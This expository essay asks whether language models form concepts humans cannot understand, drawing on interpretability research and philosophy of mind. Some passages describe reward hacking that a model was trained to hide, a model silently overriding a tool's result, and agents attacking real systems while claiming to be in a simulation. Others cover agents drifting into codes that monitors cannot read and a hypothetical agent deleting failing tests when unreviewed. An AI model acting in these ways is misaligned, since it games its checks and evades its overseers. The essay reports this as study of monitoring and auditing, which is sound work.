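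Pierucci and colleagues argue that most methods start from human labels. To train a probe for French, a researcher first has to sort sentences into French and non-French. A related method takes a trait such as flattery, has a model produce examples with and without it, and finds the direction that separates the model's activations on the two sets. Neither method can find a distinction that the researcher didn't think of. They conclude that the published results are not a fair sample of what models represent.

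This criticism applies much less to methods that do not start from labels. A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary only by reconstructing activations from a few entries at a time. Schut's team began its search for chess concepts with differences between AlphaZero's plans. If models contained many important distinctions unlike any human ones, such methods should have a reasonable chance of finding some.

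Pierucci and colleagues reply that researchers judge even these methods by whether people can label the results. Choosing features at random helps with part of this problem. Engels's team scored 1,000 random features from each autoencoder it compared, rather than selecting the most readable ones. But the score still depended on how well a language model, Llama, could describe each feature in words, so a low score could just mean that Llama had written a bad label.

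Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries used to start training natural language autoencoders, and its instructions suggested what to mention, including grammar, genre and the direction of an argument. The autoencoders' later descriptions kept the style of those summaries. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this introduces unknown biases. They also say some information may be "unverbalizable". For example, a model might be unable to describe a hidden trigger trained into it, even though other tools could detect the trigger. The Jacobian lens is more restricted, because it can produce only tokens in the model's vocabulary.

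The most suggestive case is the early runs in which the score kept rising even though the text was gibberish. That text carried information about the activations, but it could have expressed familiar ideas in a private code, so the runs don't show that the information itself was unfamiliar to humans.

Pierucci and colleagues are right that the success of these tools doesn't show that alien concepts are absent. But their argument gives no reason to think that such concepts exist, because biased tools would produce familiar results whether or not a model contained anything else. Better evidence would be the share of features that strongly affect a model's behaviour but that researchers have tried and failed to describe. Neither the variance figures nor the labelling scores measure this.

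### Are models too complex to explain?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a model's behaviour step by step through its internal mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that this can succeed only if people can understand the general methods that networks learn. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue that the project is mistaken. They compare AI models to other complex systems, such as the weather and the brain, whose behaviour comes from vast numbers of interacting parts. They doubt that anyone can reduce a terabyte-sized model to an explanation short enough for a person to grasp.

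The scale is daunting. A terabyte holds 500 billion parameters at two bytes each, and reading them at one per second would take nearly 16,000 years. Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to years of disappointing results, including those that led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to deprioritize sparse autoencoders in 2025. They prefer to start at a higher level, with patterns across many activations that correspond to broad properties such as honesty, much as meteorologists study storms without tracking molecules.

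One reply is that researchers can explain the mechanism behind a particular answer, briefly enough for anyone to follow, without explaining the whole model. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to use a calculator tool for a sum whose answer was 491. Researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model still answered 491 and did not mention the conflict. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on that answer. The researchers checked this by tracing how features influenced one another. They found that features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model processed the question, and that these features outweighed the tool's result.

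A second experiment gives Hendrycks and Hiscott more support. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a deliberate flaw. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models. Reward models are the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. The researchers then gave another model tools and asked it to find the root cause of this behavior. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They revealed features for single biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them. With a natural language autoencoder, the investigating model could find the root cause even without access to the training data.

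People can therefore learn important things from activations, but the tool that worked best here, the natural language autoencoder, is not mechanistic. Fraser-Taliente's team says it is itself a black box, since nobody can tell which part of the activations led to a given phrase. It describes what the activations contain but not how the model uses them, which is closer to the high-level approach that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend. Mechanistic work has also continued, and Arora and colleagues, for example, use ordinary neurons to trace how a model reaches its answers.

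Even if Hendrycks and Hiscott are right about mechanisms, their argument is about how long an explanation would be, rather than what kind of concepts it would use. A model could be too big for anyone to understand as a whole even if each part were easy to understand.

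## Can researchers study a representation that has no human name?

In a small enough network, researchers can explain nearly every part, including parts that make no sense at first. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer network to add numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). For example, 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and at first only memorised those. After about 10,000 rounds of training it got nearly all the other sums right too, so it must have learned a general method. Nobody had programmed that method, and it was not obvious from the network's weights.

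### Addition by rotation

Nanda and colleagues worked out that the network treats numbers as angles. Take a whole number k, called a frequency, and let w = 2πk/113. The number a becomes the point on a circle with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b becomes another point in the same way. The network then adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

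sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, it compares the total with every possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. Sums above 112 need no special treatment, because adding 113 to a number changes its angle by a whole number of full turns, which brings it back to the same point.

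With k = 14, the number 100 has an angle of 140.2° and 50 has an angle of 70.1°. Their sum, 210.3°, is the angle for 37. But 45 has an angle of 207.1°, only 3.2° away, so this wrong answer scores 0.998. The network separates such close answers by using five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adding the scores. An answer that nearly matches at one frequency is usually far off at another. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer only 2.59.

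The waves in the weights could have been a by-product of training, so Nanda's team tested the explanation by deleting parts of the network's computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the loss much worse. Keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70%, which suggests that the rest of the output was mostly noise. The team also found ten directions in the activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten halved the loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

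Anyone who has studied trigonometry can check this method, but it would be hard to guess from single neurons. A neuron tuned to k = 42 repeats its response every 2.7 numbers, so the sums that activate it look arbitrary. Explaining this one simple task took a great deal of manual work, and other networks may add differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different training settings led to qualitatively different methods. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) proposes an explanation for why waves like these emerge so reliably from random starting weights.

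### Circles and curves in language models

Large language models contain circles too, including the weekday circle that a sparse autoencoder can miss. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found this circle and another for the months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They count a two-dimensional feature as genuine only if no change of axes splits it into simpler ones, which is true of a circle. Latitude and longitude, by contrast, are two separate features if they vary independently, and dog breeds are several if no two are ever active together.

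A researcher looking for single directions would miss the circle. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around it, and the researcher measures how far each one extends towards Monday. Monday scores 1, Tuesday and Sunday both score 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday both score −0.22, and Thursday and Friday both score −0.90. The measurement is accurate, but the researcher can't use it to distinguish Tuesday from Sunday.

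Sparse autoencoders tend to break the circle into pieces instead, because the penalty on active entries favours one entry per day over two coordinates that are usually both active. Engels and colleagues recovered the circle by grouping entries with similar directions and plotting each group's combined output. With an unfamiliar curve, a researcher might find dozens of fragments that are hard to label, even if the whole curve had a simple meaning.

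*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks when it continues a text with lines of a fixed width. The model receives tokens rather than a picture of the page, so it has to track how many characters the line already contains. It represents this count as a position along a curve that bends through several dimensions, and single features cover only stretches of the curve. Attention then rotates this curve relative to a similar one for the line width, which gives an estimate of the space left. Few people would have thought to look for this curve, and the mechanism is strange, but the number of characters left on a line is easy to understand.

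### When a shape suggests too much

Finding a neat shape does not show how a model uses it, or whether every part of it means something. Engels and colleagues tested the weekday circle by asking Mistral 7B and Meta's open model Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. They moved the point on the circle from one day to another and replaced the rest of the activations with averages. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer. The circle therefore represented the starting day, and the natural guess was that the models found the answer by rotating around it.

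*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B, works differently. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 into February. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem, the model usually answered with the sum, such as 14, or the sum plus 100, and never with a month. The model had the correct sum for many questions it got wrong. For example, it could work out that 20 months after October is "month 30" but fail to convert 30 into June. The addition relies on waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which are much like those in Nanda's network but do not match the 12-month circle.

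The spaces between the days are also less meaningful than they appear. Engels's team noticed that "very early on Tuesday" falls slightly towards Monday on the circle, which suggested that positions between days might stand for times of day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that clock times shift the position by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it by similar amounts. Moving the activations halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by about a minute at most. An equally large change in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

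Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekdays behave more like seven separate states than a continuous ring. They caution that curves for continuous properties such as colour may be different, since days are already separate things. But their results show how a search for alien concepts could go wrong. A researcher could pick a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday, record its exact coordinates and find no human word for it, but the model might not use that point to represent anything.

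### Identifying a structure without interpreting it

Pierucci and colleagues propose a way to study internal structures before anyone knows what they mean. They separate identifying a representation from interpreting it, two tasks that researchers often treat as one. Identifying a representation means being able to locate it, measure when it is active and change it with predictable results. Interpreting it means saying what distinction it stands for. In 1967, for example, astronomers located a source of radio pulses and measured that they repeated every 1.34 seconds before they knew that the source was a spinning neutron star.

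Pierucci and colleagues would start from the model rather than from a list of human labels, to avoid finding only what people already have words for. They look for three signs of a xeno-representation:

1. Researchers can find the same structure repeatedly across a defined range of contexts.
2. Changing it has specific, reproducible effects on the model's computation or behaviour.
3. Attempts to describe its meaning are weak or keep changing, although the structure itself stays stable.

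A structure's effects don't have to be meaningful to people, as long as researchers can define and measure them. For example, a hypothetical structure might make the first and fifteenth words of an output more likely to contain the letter "a". Researchers could also map which other structures lie close to a given structure and which transformations leave it unchanged.

Pierucci and colleagues recommend several controls, because almost any large change to a model's activations will affect its output. Researchers should compare the output after the intervention with the output after random changes of the same size, and with the unmodified model's output on the same input. They should check that the text stays fluent, and repeat the test with different prompts. When they remove a structure, they need to justify what they put in its place, since zero may not mean "absent". On the weekday circle,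 for instance, zero could be the centre, which doesn't represent any day.

Researchers should also test a candidate structure on new data, with a fixed procedure. If a team screens 1,000 structures and each has a 1% chance of appearing to have an effect by luck, about ten will pass. Repeating the test on the same data would not reveal that those results were due to luck.

To weigh the results, Pierucci and colleagues suggest a Bayes factor:

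BF = P(data | H₁) / P(data | H₀)

Under H₀, the changes come from context and general disruption, while H₁ also includes a possible effect specific to the structure. Suppose random changes make a model choose a different tool half the time, while changing the candidate structure does so in 15 of 20 trials. The chance of exactly 15 under H₀ is about 1.5%. If every rate of switching tools from 0 to 1 is equally likely under H₁, each count from 0 to 20 has a chance of 1/21, or about 4.8%. The Bayes factor is about 3.2, which is modest evidence for H₁. With 18 of 20, it would be about 260. Even a very high factor would show only that the structure has its own effect, not that its meaning is beyond human understanding.

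Pierucci and colleagues report no confirmed case of a representation that has no human name. In one of their hypothetical examples, a feature responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music and a late branch in a computer program because of some relation more exact than "an expectation that turns out wrong". In another, a model steered from "love" towards Gödel's second incompleteness theorem passes through intermediate states for which people have no concept. They add that a midpoint matters only if it is stable and affects the model's computation. The results for Monday and Tuesday show that even related concepts may have no such midpoint.

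Their most general example is the xenofold, which is spread over so many layers, attention patterns and groups of activations that researchers would have to identify it by how its parts relate and what they do together. Being spread out would not make a structure alien, though. Researchers explained the line-counting mechanism, which also involves several parts of a model, by combining many partial views.

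### Alien, or not yet understood?

Nanda's addition network would probably have met all three requirements, and so looked like a xeno-representation, until somebody recognised the trigonometry. The same patterns appeared across different sums, removing them ruined the answers, and labels based on examples would have been poor and inconsistent. Whether researchers can describe a structure therefore depends partly on who tries, what tools they have and how long they spend.

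Pierucci and colleagues accept that a structure with a clear causal role may later turn out to have an ordinary interpretation. Engels and colleagues faced the same uncertainty when they ranked 1,000 groups of dictionary entries by how likely each was to be a genuine two-dimensional feature. The weekday circle came ninth. The researchers were unsure whether they had failed to interpret some of the other high-scoring groups, their method was too weak, or few such features existed. Groups like these would be natural candidates for the test Pierucci's team proposes.

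Researchers could learn more from a failure to explain a structure by also testing their methods on mechanisms they already know. Suppose a team studies ten networks trained to use unfamiliar but explainable methods, such as addition by rotation, and works out nine of them. If the team then fails to explain a naturally learned structure of similar size, lack of skill is a less likely reason. If it works out only two of the ten, researchers can learn little from that failure. They could also try to teach people the structure through examples, as Schut's team did with chess, and test them on new cases.

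None of this could prove that a structure is untranslatable, because the next attempt might succeed, and a single good explanation would show that a supposed alien concept was not alien. Researchers can realistically hope to rank candidates by how much effort has failed to explain them, but to claim that humans could never explain one, they would need an argument about human limits in general.

### New words for machine concepts

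Hewitt and colleagues suggest coining new words for machine concepts instead of forcing them into old ones. They propose a label such as "sentiment_M" for a neuron that OpenAI researchers named the "sentiment neuron". The new label would remind people that the machine's concept may differ from the human one.

Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only that word's embedding, so the model's behaviour doesn't change when a prompt leaves the word out. Each training example pairs a prompt containing the new word with a preferred response and a rejected one. Training adjusts the embedding until the word makes the preferred kind of response more likely. A user can then put the word in ordinary sentences and combine it with other words.

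Hewitt and colleagues tested this on Gemma, a Google model. They replaced "ensure" with a new word in requests for long answers of a set length. The unmodified model never met the length requirement on the test prompts, but with the new word it met the requirement much more often. They used another new word to request variety. Without it, in a game of guessing a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses gave it only about a 20% chance of finding the right number. Ten random guesses would give a 69% chance. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied and greatly improved its chances.

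Those two experiments taught human concepts to a machine. To study a machine's concept, the researchers had Gemma score its own answers and trained a word, "good_M", on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When asked for an "extremely good_M" tiramisu recipe, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When asked for an "extremely not good_M" response, it refused to give a recipe, although the training had not included "not". Gemma gave refusals some of its lowest scores, so people learned something about its standards from this response. The difference in average scores was modest, at 3.8 against 3.2 out of 5.

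Hewitt and colleagues argue that a new short word is easier to reuse and combine than a longer description made from existing words, though they accept that such descriptions may be possible. English speakers could manage without "house", but they would find it hard to coin "houseboat" or "courthouse" without it. Hewitt and colleagues also acknowledge that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. In Pierucci's terms, a new word identifies a concept without interpreting it, but people can then use the word in many sentences and learn from the results.

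The demonstrations don't yet show that this works for an unfamiliar concept, because length and variety are human ideas and "good_M" is a version of a human idea. The method also needs examples sorted into preferred and rejected responses. Researchers could perhaps produce these for an unnamed internal structure by strengthening it and treating the changed outputs as preferred. They could then test whether people who had practised with the word could predict its effect in new prompts.

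### Monitoring something without a name

A structure can be useful for safety before anyone knows what it means. Pierucci and colleagues point out that safety tests cover dangers people can already describe, such as deception or power-seeking. A model's behaviour might depend on internal distinctions that these categories miss. Researchers could watch for an unnamed structure that often precedes harmful actions, and block the action or suppress the structure when it appears.

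A model's own account may not be enough to identify the cause of its behavior. Pierucci and colleagues describe Anthropic's investigation of cybersecurity tests in which Claude models reached real computer systems by mistake. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence that it was not. Making it clearer that the systems were real did not reliably stop the attacks, and Anthropic warned against inferring what the model believed from its written reasoning alone. Pierucci and colleagues say the case is not evidence of a xeno-representation.

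They expect the problem to grow when developers train AI systems to cooperate with one another. This training rewards messages that help the receiving system, whether or not people can read them. In one experiment they cite, systems got near-perfect results using a code that people found hard to interpret. In another, systems that started with human language drifted away from it when researchers rewarded them only for completing a task. A monitor that reads the messages could miss what they cause the receiving system to do.

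Once people understand a mechanism, they can monitor its development, as researchers did with Nanda's network. By measuring how well the network did with only its five main frequencies, they saw the addition method developing before accuracy on new sums jumped. But they first had to analyse the finished network to learn which frequencies mattered, and they still had no general way to predict when such a jump would come.

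Prediction is harder still with an unnamed structure. Suppose a coding agent sometimes deletes tests that its program fails, and a certain structure is always active shortly beforehand. In every recorded case, the deadline was close and nobody was reviewing the work. The structure might track the deadline, the lack of review or something else that coincided with them. A monitor for the structure would work well in similar cases, but its users could not say what to expect if the deadline were close and a reviewer were present. They could test that situation, but not every situation the agent might meet. A correct interpretation would let them work out what to expect in untested situations.

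## Could some machine concepts be closed to humans in principle?

Experiments alone cannot show that people will never be able to understand a structure inside a model. Philosophers debated the limits of the human mind long before language models existed. Some think people probably cannot form certain concepts, while others think this claim makes little sense, or that human understanding has no fixed limit.

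### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn gives a precise version of the pessimistic view in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989). A mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory that its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp. Monkeys, for example, are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, but electrons are still real. Human brains also evolved and have their own blind spots, so McGinn sees no reason to assume that they can form every concept a true theory might need.

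People can't see ultraviolet light, but they can work out a theory of it from its effects, so lacking a sense is not enough for closure. McGinn imagines a mind that can't do this because all its ideas are copies of things it has perceived, as David Hume thought was true of human minds. Such a mind could watch water boil but never form the idea of a molecule. If it noticed that boiling needs an explanation, it would stay puzzled for ever and might mistake its own limits for a mystery in nature.

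McGinn thinks people are in this position with consciousness. Some natural property of the brain must explain why brains produce experiences, and people have two ways to look for it. They can introspect, but this shows them only their experiences and not how those depend on the brain. They can also study the brain through their senses, but they then perceive it only as an object in space, and no arrangement of parts in space seems to explain an experience. McGinn argues that theorising doesn't help, because people form ideas of hidden things by extending what they observe. They formed the idea of a molecule by imagining ordinary objects on a much smaller scale, but extending what they observe of brain tissue only gives them ideas of more things of the same kind. Greater intelligence would not help either if people still formed concepts this way.

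This is a better argument than a comparison with dogs or cats, because McGinn explains how people form concepts and why that keeps them from forming a particular one. There seems to be no comparable argument about any concept in a neural network. McGinn's account suggests that such an argument would be hard to construct, because he accepts that mathematical concepts don't seem to depend on perception or introspection. A network's internal states are lists of numbers, so mathematics is a natural way to study them.

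McGinn's argument also does not show that machines would do better than people. An alien concept must be one that a machine can grasp but people cannot, just as people can grasp arithmetic but armadillos cannot. McGinn leaves open whether any possible mind could explain consciousness. He thinks a mind that could would have to be radically different from ours, perhaps forming all its concepts the way people form mathematical ones.

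Earlier claims of this kind are a further reason for caution. John Locke thought people could never attain the true science of matter, because perception limits their ideas of it. McGinn concedes that Locke now appears to have been wrong.

### What the bat example covers

The best-known example of something people can't grasp comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's essay *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* Nagel argued that people could know the objective facts about a bat and still be unable to imagine what it experiences when it finds its way by echoes. McGinn takes this as a case of closure. He holds that a creature can form concepts only of the kinds of experience it has itself, so a person blind from birth can't grasp what it is like to see red. Because McGinn regards such experiences as simple rather than complex, more time or more room for notes wouldn't help.

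However, the bat example concerns experience, whereas a machine concept is a distinction that a model draws and uses. People can understand the distinctions bats draw with echoes. For example, sound travels at about 343 metres a second, so if an echo comes back from a moth after 10 milliseconds, the moth is about 1.7 metres away. Engineers build sonar on the same principle. People lack only the bat's experience, and whether AI systems have experiences is a separate question. Pierucci and colleagues mention the bat only as an analogy and say that their argument is about representation.

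Nagel speculated that people might develop an "objective phenomenology", a way of describing experiences that would make them easier to relate to physical facts. McGinn doubts that this is possible.

### If ants gave the orders

If people could not form a concept, they also could not ask for anything that depended on it. *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, considers what this would mean for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want. Conitzer supposes that an AI is as far beyond people as people are beyond ants. Nobody can give an example of an option that no human could think of, so he writes a series of fictional memoirs about humans who must do what ants want, as the ants themselves would understand it.

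In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters. When a disease destroys the colonies, they have no idea what to do, because nothing the ants wanted had led them to study disease. Conitzer then varies the arrangement:

- Humans who enjoy killing anteaters breed them on farms and release them beside the colonies.
- Humans who may only give the ants information can tell them where to find food but can't explain infection.
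- Humans who may take only actions that ants would recognise lead sick ants away from the colony, but they are not free to develop a treatment for the fungus that is killing them.

In the last memoir, a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood physics. It decides to send some ants through space at close to the speed of light so they can watch other colonies develop at high speed. Conitzer doubts there is a right answer, because ants that could understand the choice would no longer be ants as we know them.

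McGinn's imaginary mind at least knows that something puzzles it, but the ants affected by these plans don't know that they are missing anything. Like the ants, people could be closed to a machine concept without noticing, so the lack of known examples is only weak evidence that there are none.

Conitzer assumes such a gap to ask what would follow, so the memoirs, like the comparisons with dogs and cats, are not evidence that one will exist. And people, unlike ants, can learn things their ancestors never knew.

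Conitzer considers the possibility that AI's understanding will not go far beyond what people can achieve. A superhuman system might understand every subject about as well as a very talented person could understand one of them after a lifetime of study. Or it might reach a level that people could reach only by working together for a few generations. In either case, people could still follow its reasons with a lot of effort and help.

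He finds it implausible that human intelligence is already near a limit, given how recently humans evolved. He thinks it more plausible that language, culture and help from AI can keep extending human understanding. But he doesn't see how anyone could be confident that humans can understand everything important. He suggests that quantum physics may be close to the limit, because people still have little intuitive grasp of it after a century.

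Quantum physics is a doubtful example, though. Physicists can state the theory, teach it to students and use it to make very accurate predictions. They may be unable to picture what it describes, but they can represent it and reason with it. People could do none of this with a concept that was closed to them in McGinn's sense.

### Could anyone recognise an untranslatable concept?

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, the philosopher Donald Davidson (1973) doubts that we could ever have grounds for calling another mind's concepts completely beyond us. A conceptual scheme is a system of categories for organising experience. Davidson treats two languages as sharing a scheme if people can translate one into the other. A completely alien scheme would therefore need a language that nobody could translate into ours, and he asks what reason we would have to call it a language.

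Suppose explorers meet creatures that make long, complicated noises. To treat the noises as statements, the explorers must assume the creatures have beliefs and intend to express them. But it is hard to see how the explorers could attribute detailed beliefs to the creatures without translating the noises. A go-between would not help. Davidson imagines a speaker of Saturnian, which we can translate, who claims to translate Plutonian, which we can't. We would need some way to know that the speaker really was translating, and we might reasonably wonder whether we had misunderstood the speaker's Saturnian instead.

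Davidson then considers another test, which counts a scheme as alien if it is largely true but untranslatable. He objects that we don't understand truth in a language independently of translation. For example, the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. A satisfactory theory of truth for German, stated in English, must give a statement like this for every German sentence, and the second half of each statement translates the German. Nobody could complete these statements for an untranslatable language.

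He accepts that translation can fail in places. One language may have words with no match in another, and people can recognise the gap because they understand most of the rest of the language. But he sees no clear line between having different concepts and having different beliefs. If a friend with good eyesight points to a nearby ketch and calls it a yawl (both are two-masted sailing boats), the friend may be mistaken, but more probably uses the word differently. We can interpret other people only by assuming that they are right about most things, so we could never have grounds to judge that their concepts were radically different from ours.

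*In defence of a Dogma* (2004) argues that Davidson equivocates when he moves from the claim that there are no untranslatable languages to the claim that there are no alternative conceptual schemes.

Davidson's argument is strongest against the idea that a machine's concepts might have nothing in common with ours. The usual claim about alien concepts is that a model has some untranslatable ones among many familiar ones, and the argument is weaker here because Davidson thinks we can recognise a partial failure of translation. Researchers also don't depend on a model's speech, because they can identify a structure in its activations and measure the structure's effects without interpreting it.

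But a structure can have effects without representing anything. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's paraphrase, one of Harding's tests for a representation is that the activations must be able to misrepresent a property. Researchers can't run this test on a structure if they can't say what it represents. Pierucci and colleagues don't include misrepresentation among their signs of a xeno-representation, so someone could accept that a structure shows all of those signs and still call it a mechanism rather than a concept.

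McGinn would presumably reply that a concept can exist whether or not people can confirm it. That seems right, but it gives no reason to believe that any particular alien concept exists.

### Are people universal explainers?

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are universal explainers, who can in principle understand anything that anyone can explain. A more powerful mind might be faster and have a better memory, but people can make up the difference with writing, computers and other tools.

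Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on Deutsch's idea in their principle of explanatory optimism. The strong version is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence within some "explanatory complexity class", given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. The weak version is only that people can understand most of what is important.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi present both versions as conjectures for other researchers to state precisely and then prove or refute. Much depends on the definition of the complexity class, which they leave open. If the class contained only intelligences that people can understand, the principle would be true by definition. If it contained every neural network, one important alien concept would refute the strong version. The weak version also needs a way to measure "most". They suggest variance explained, but the experiments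 on J-space showed that a small share of the variance can have a large effect on a model's reasoning.

They think that if even the weak version is false, researchers who hope to make AI safer by explaining its mechanisms should consider other approaches. If the strong version is true, people can learn anything that machines discover.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare explanatory universality with universality in computing. A universal computer can run any program that another computer can, provided it has enough time and memory. A person with pencil and paper can follow the same instructions, so people could in principle carry out any neural network's computation by hand. To produce one token, Chinchilla needs about 140 billion additions and multiplications, roughly two for each parameter. At one per second, that would take a person more than 4,400 years. Computers can do it in a fraction of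 a second, so tools can overcome this kind of limit.

But people can carry out a computation without understanding it. Many children can do long division without knowing why it works. Someone could do all the arithmetic in Nanda's addition network and never notice that it was adding angles. Interpretability researchers can already calculate every step in a network, but they still have to work out what those steps accomplish. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar point about compression. A good explanation is shorter than the data it explains, but a zip file is also shorter than its contents and usually doesn't help anyone understand them.

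Universality in computing is also too common to support Deutsch's claim by itself. A programmable calculator with unlimited memory would have it too. If brains work by computation, that calculator could slowly simulate a physicist's brain. The simulated physicist might understand quantum mechanics, but few people would conclude that the calculator did. Similarly, a person who simulated a mind with an alien concept would not necessarily acquire the concept.

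Deutsch's claim therefore requires universality in explanation rather than computation. McGinn denies that people have it. He argues that the bat's experience is a counterexample to the view that a rational mind can come to grasp every concept. But this counterexample is about experience, so it does not show that people would fail to understand the distinctions a machine uses.

Past cases support Deutsch's view. People came to understand matter in ways that Locke thought impossible, and mathematicians have been able to follow the AI disproof of Erdős's conjecture. These successes are a reason to keep trying when an explanation fails, but they don't prove that people will always succeed.

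It is also unclear how much tools can help people understand. A notebook can store a million steps, but its reader still has to see how they fit together, and people can keep only a few things in mind at once. They usually manage by grouping steps, naming each group and treating it as a single thing. Mathematicians do this whenever they use a theorem without going back over its proof. Nobody knows whether every structure a network might learn can be divided this way. If some can't, people might be able to check every part and still not understand the whole.

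### More properties than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues approach human limits by comparing the number of properties a network has with the number of descriptions people could write. They define a property as any set of the network's possible internal states. For example, the property "unit 7 is on" is the set of all states in which unit 7 is on, but any set of states chosen at random also counts as a property.

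A description, whether in words, mathematics or computer code, is a finite string of symbols. In principle, somebody could list every possible description, starting with the one-symbol strings in alphabetical order, then the two-symbol strings, and so on. Every description has a numbered place in this list, so mathematicians call the set of descriptions countable.

If the network has infinitely many possible states, a theorem by Georg Cantor shows that nobody can list all its properties in this way. Suppose we have a complete list of properties, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. We match each property with a different state, z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on, and build a new property, D. If P₁ contains z₁, we leave z₁ out of D, and if it doesn't, we put z₁ in. We do the same for every other property and its matching state. D then differs from each property on the list over at least one state, so D isn't on the list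 and the list isn't complete. Since descriptions fit in a numbered list and properties don't, some properties have no description.

Real networks store their numbers with finite precision, so they have a finite number of states. N states allow 2ᴺ properties, because each property can include or exclude each state. Ten on-off units have 1,024 (2¹⁰) states and therefore about 1.8×10³⁰⁸ (2¹⁰²⁴) properties.

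Every one of these properties can be described by writing down a yes or a no for each of the 1,024 states. That takes 1,024 bits, the same as a 128-character text message at eight bits per character. But fewer than one property in 16 million can have a description of under 1,000 bits, because there are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings that short. With 100 units there are about 1.3×10³⁰ states, and nobody could store the full list for a typical property. Pierucci and colleagues accept that in real networks the gap is between compact descriptions and impossibly long ones.

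The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't show that machines have concepts that are closed to people. The same count applies to brains. Ten neurons, each either firing or silent, also have 1,024 states and 2¹⁰²⁴ properties, and a human brain has far more neurons. Nearly all sets of brain states therefore have no description that anyone could use, but we don't conclude that people think with concepts that no human can understand.

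Nearly all the properties in the count are also arbitrary sets that no model uses, as Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge. To use a property, a network needs weights that distinguish the states in it from the rest. Suppose a single neuron takes the ten units as input and either fires or doesn't. It has ten weights and one bias term, which take 176 bits if each is stored in 16. There are only 2¹⁷⁶ ways to set those bits, so training could make the neuron pick out at most 2¹⁷⁶ of the 2¹⁰²⁴ properties. The 176 bits, together with the rule for using them, describe whichever property the neuron picks out.

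A larger network's weights and program are also a finite string, so any property the network picks out has a finite description, even if we imagine that the network has infinitely many states. No such network could use a property that has no description at all. But a finite description may still be useless to people. Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and reading them would not explain the properties the network picks out.

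Counting therefore can't settle whether McGinn or Deutsch is right about machine concepts. The answer depends on whether people can learn explanations of the few properties that trained models use. Pierucci and colleagues themselves say that whether any of those properties fall outside human concepts is an empirical question.
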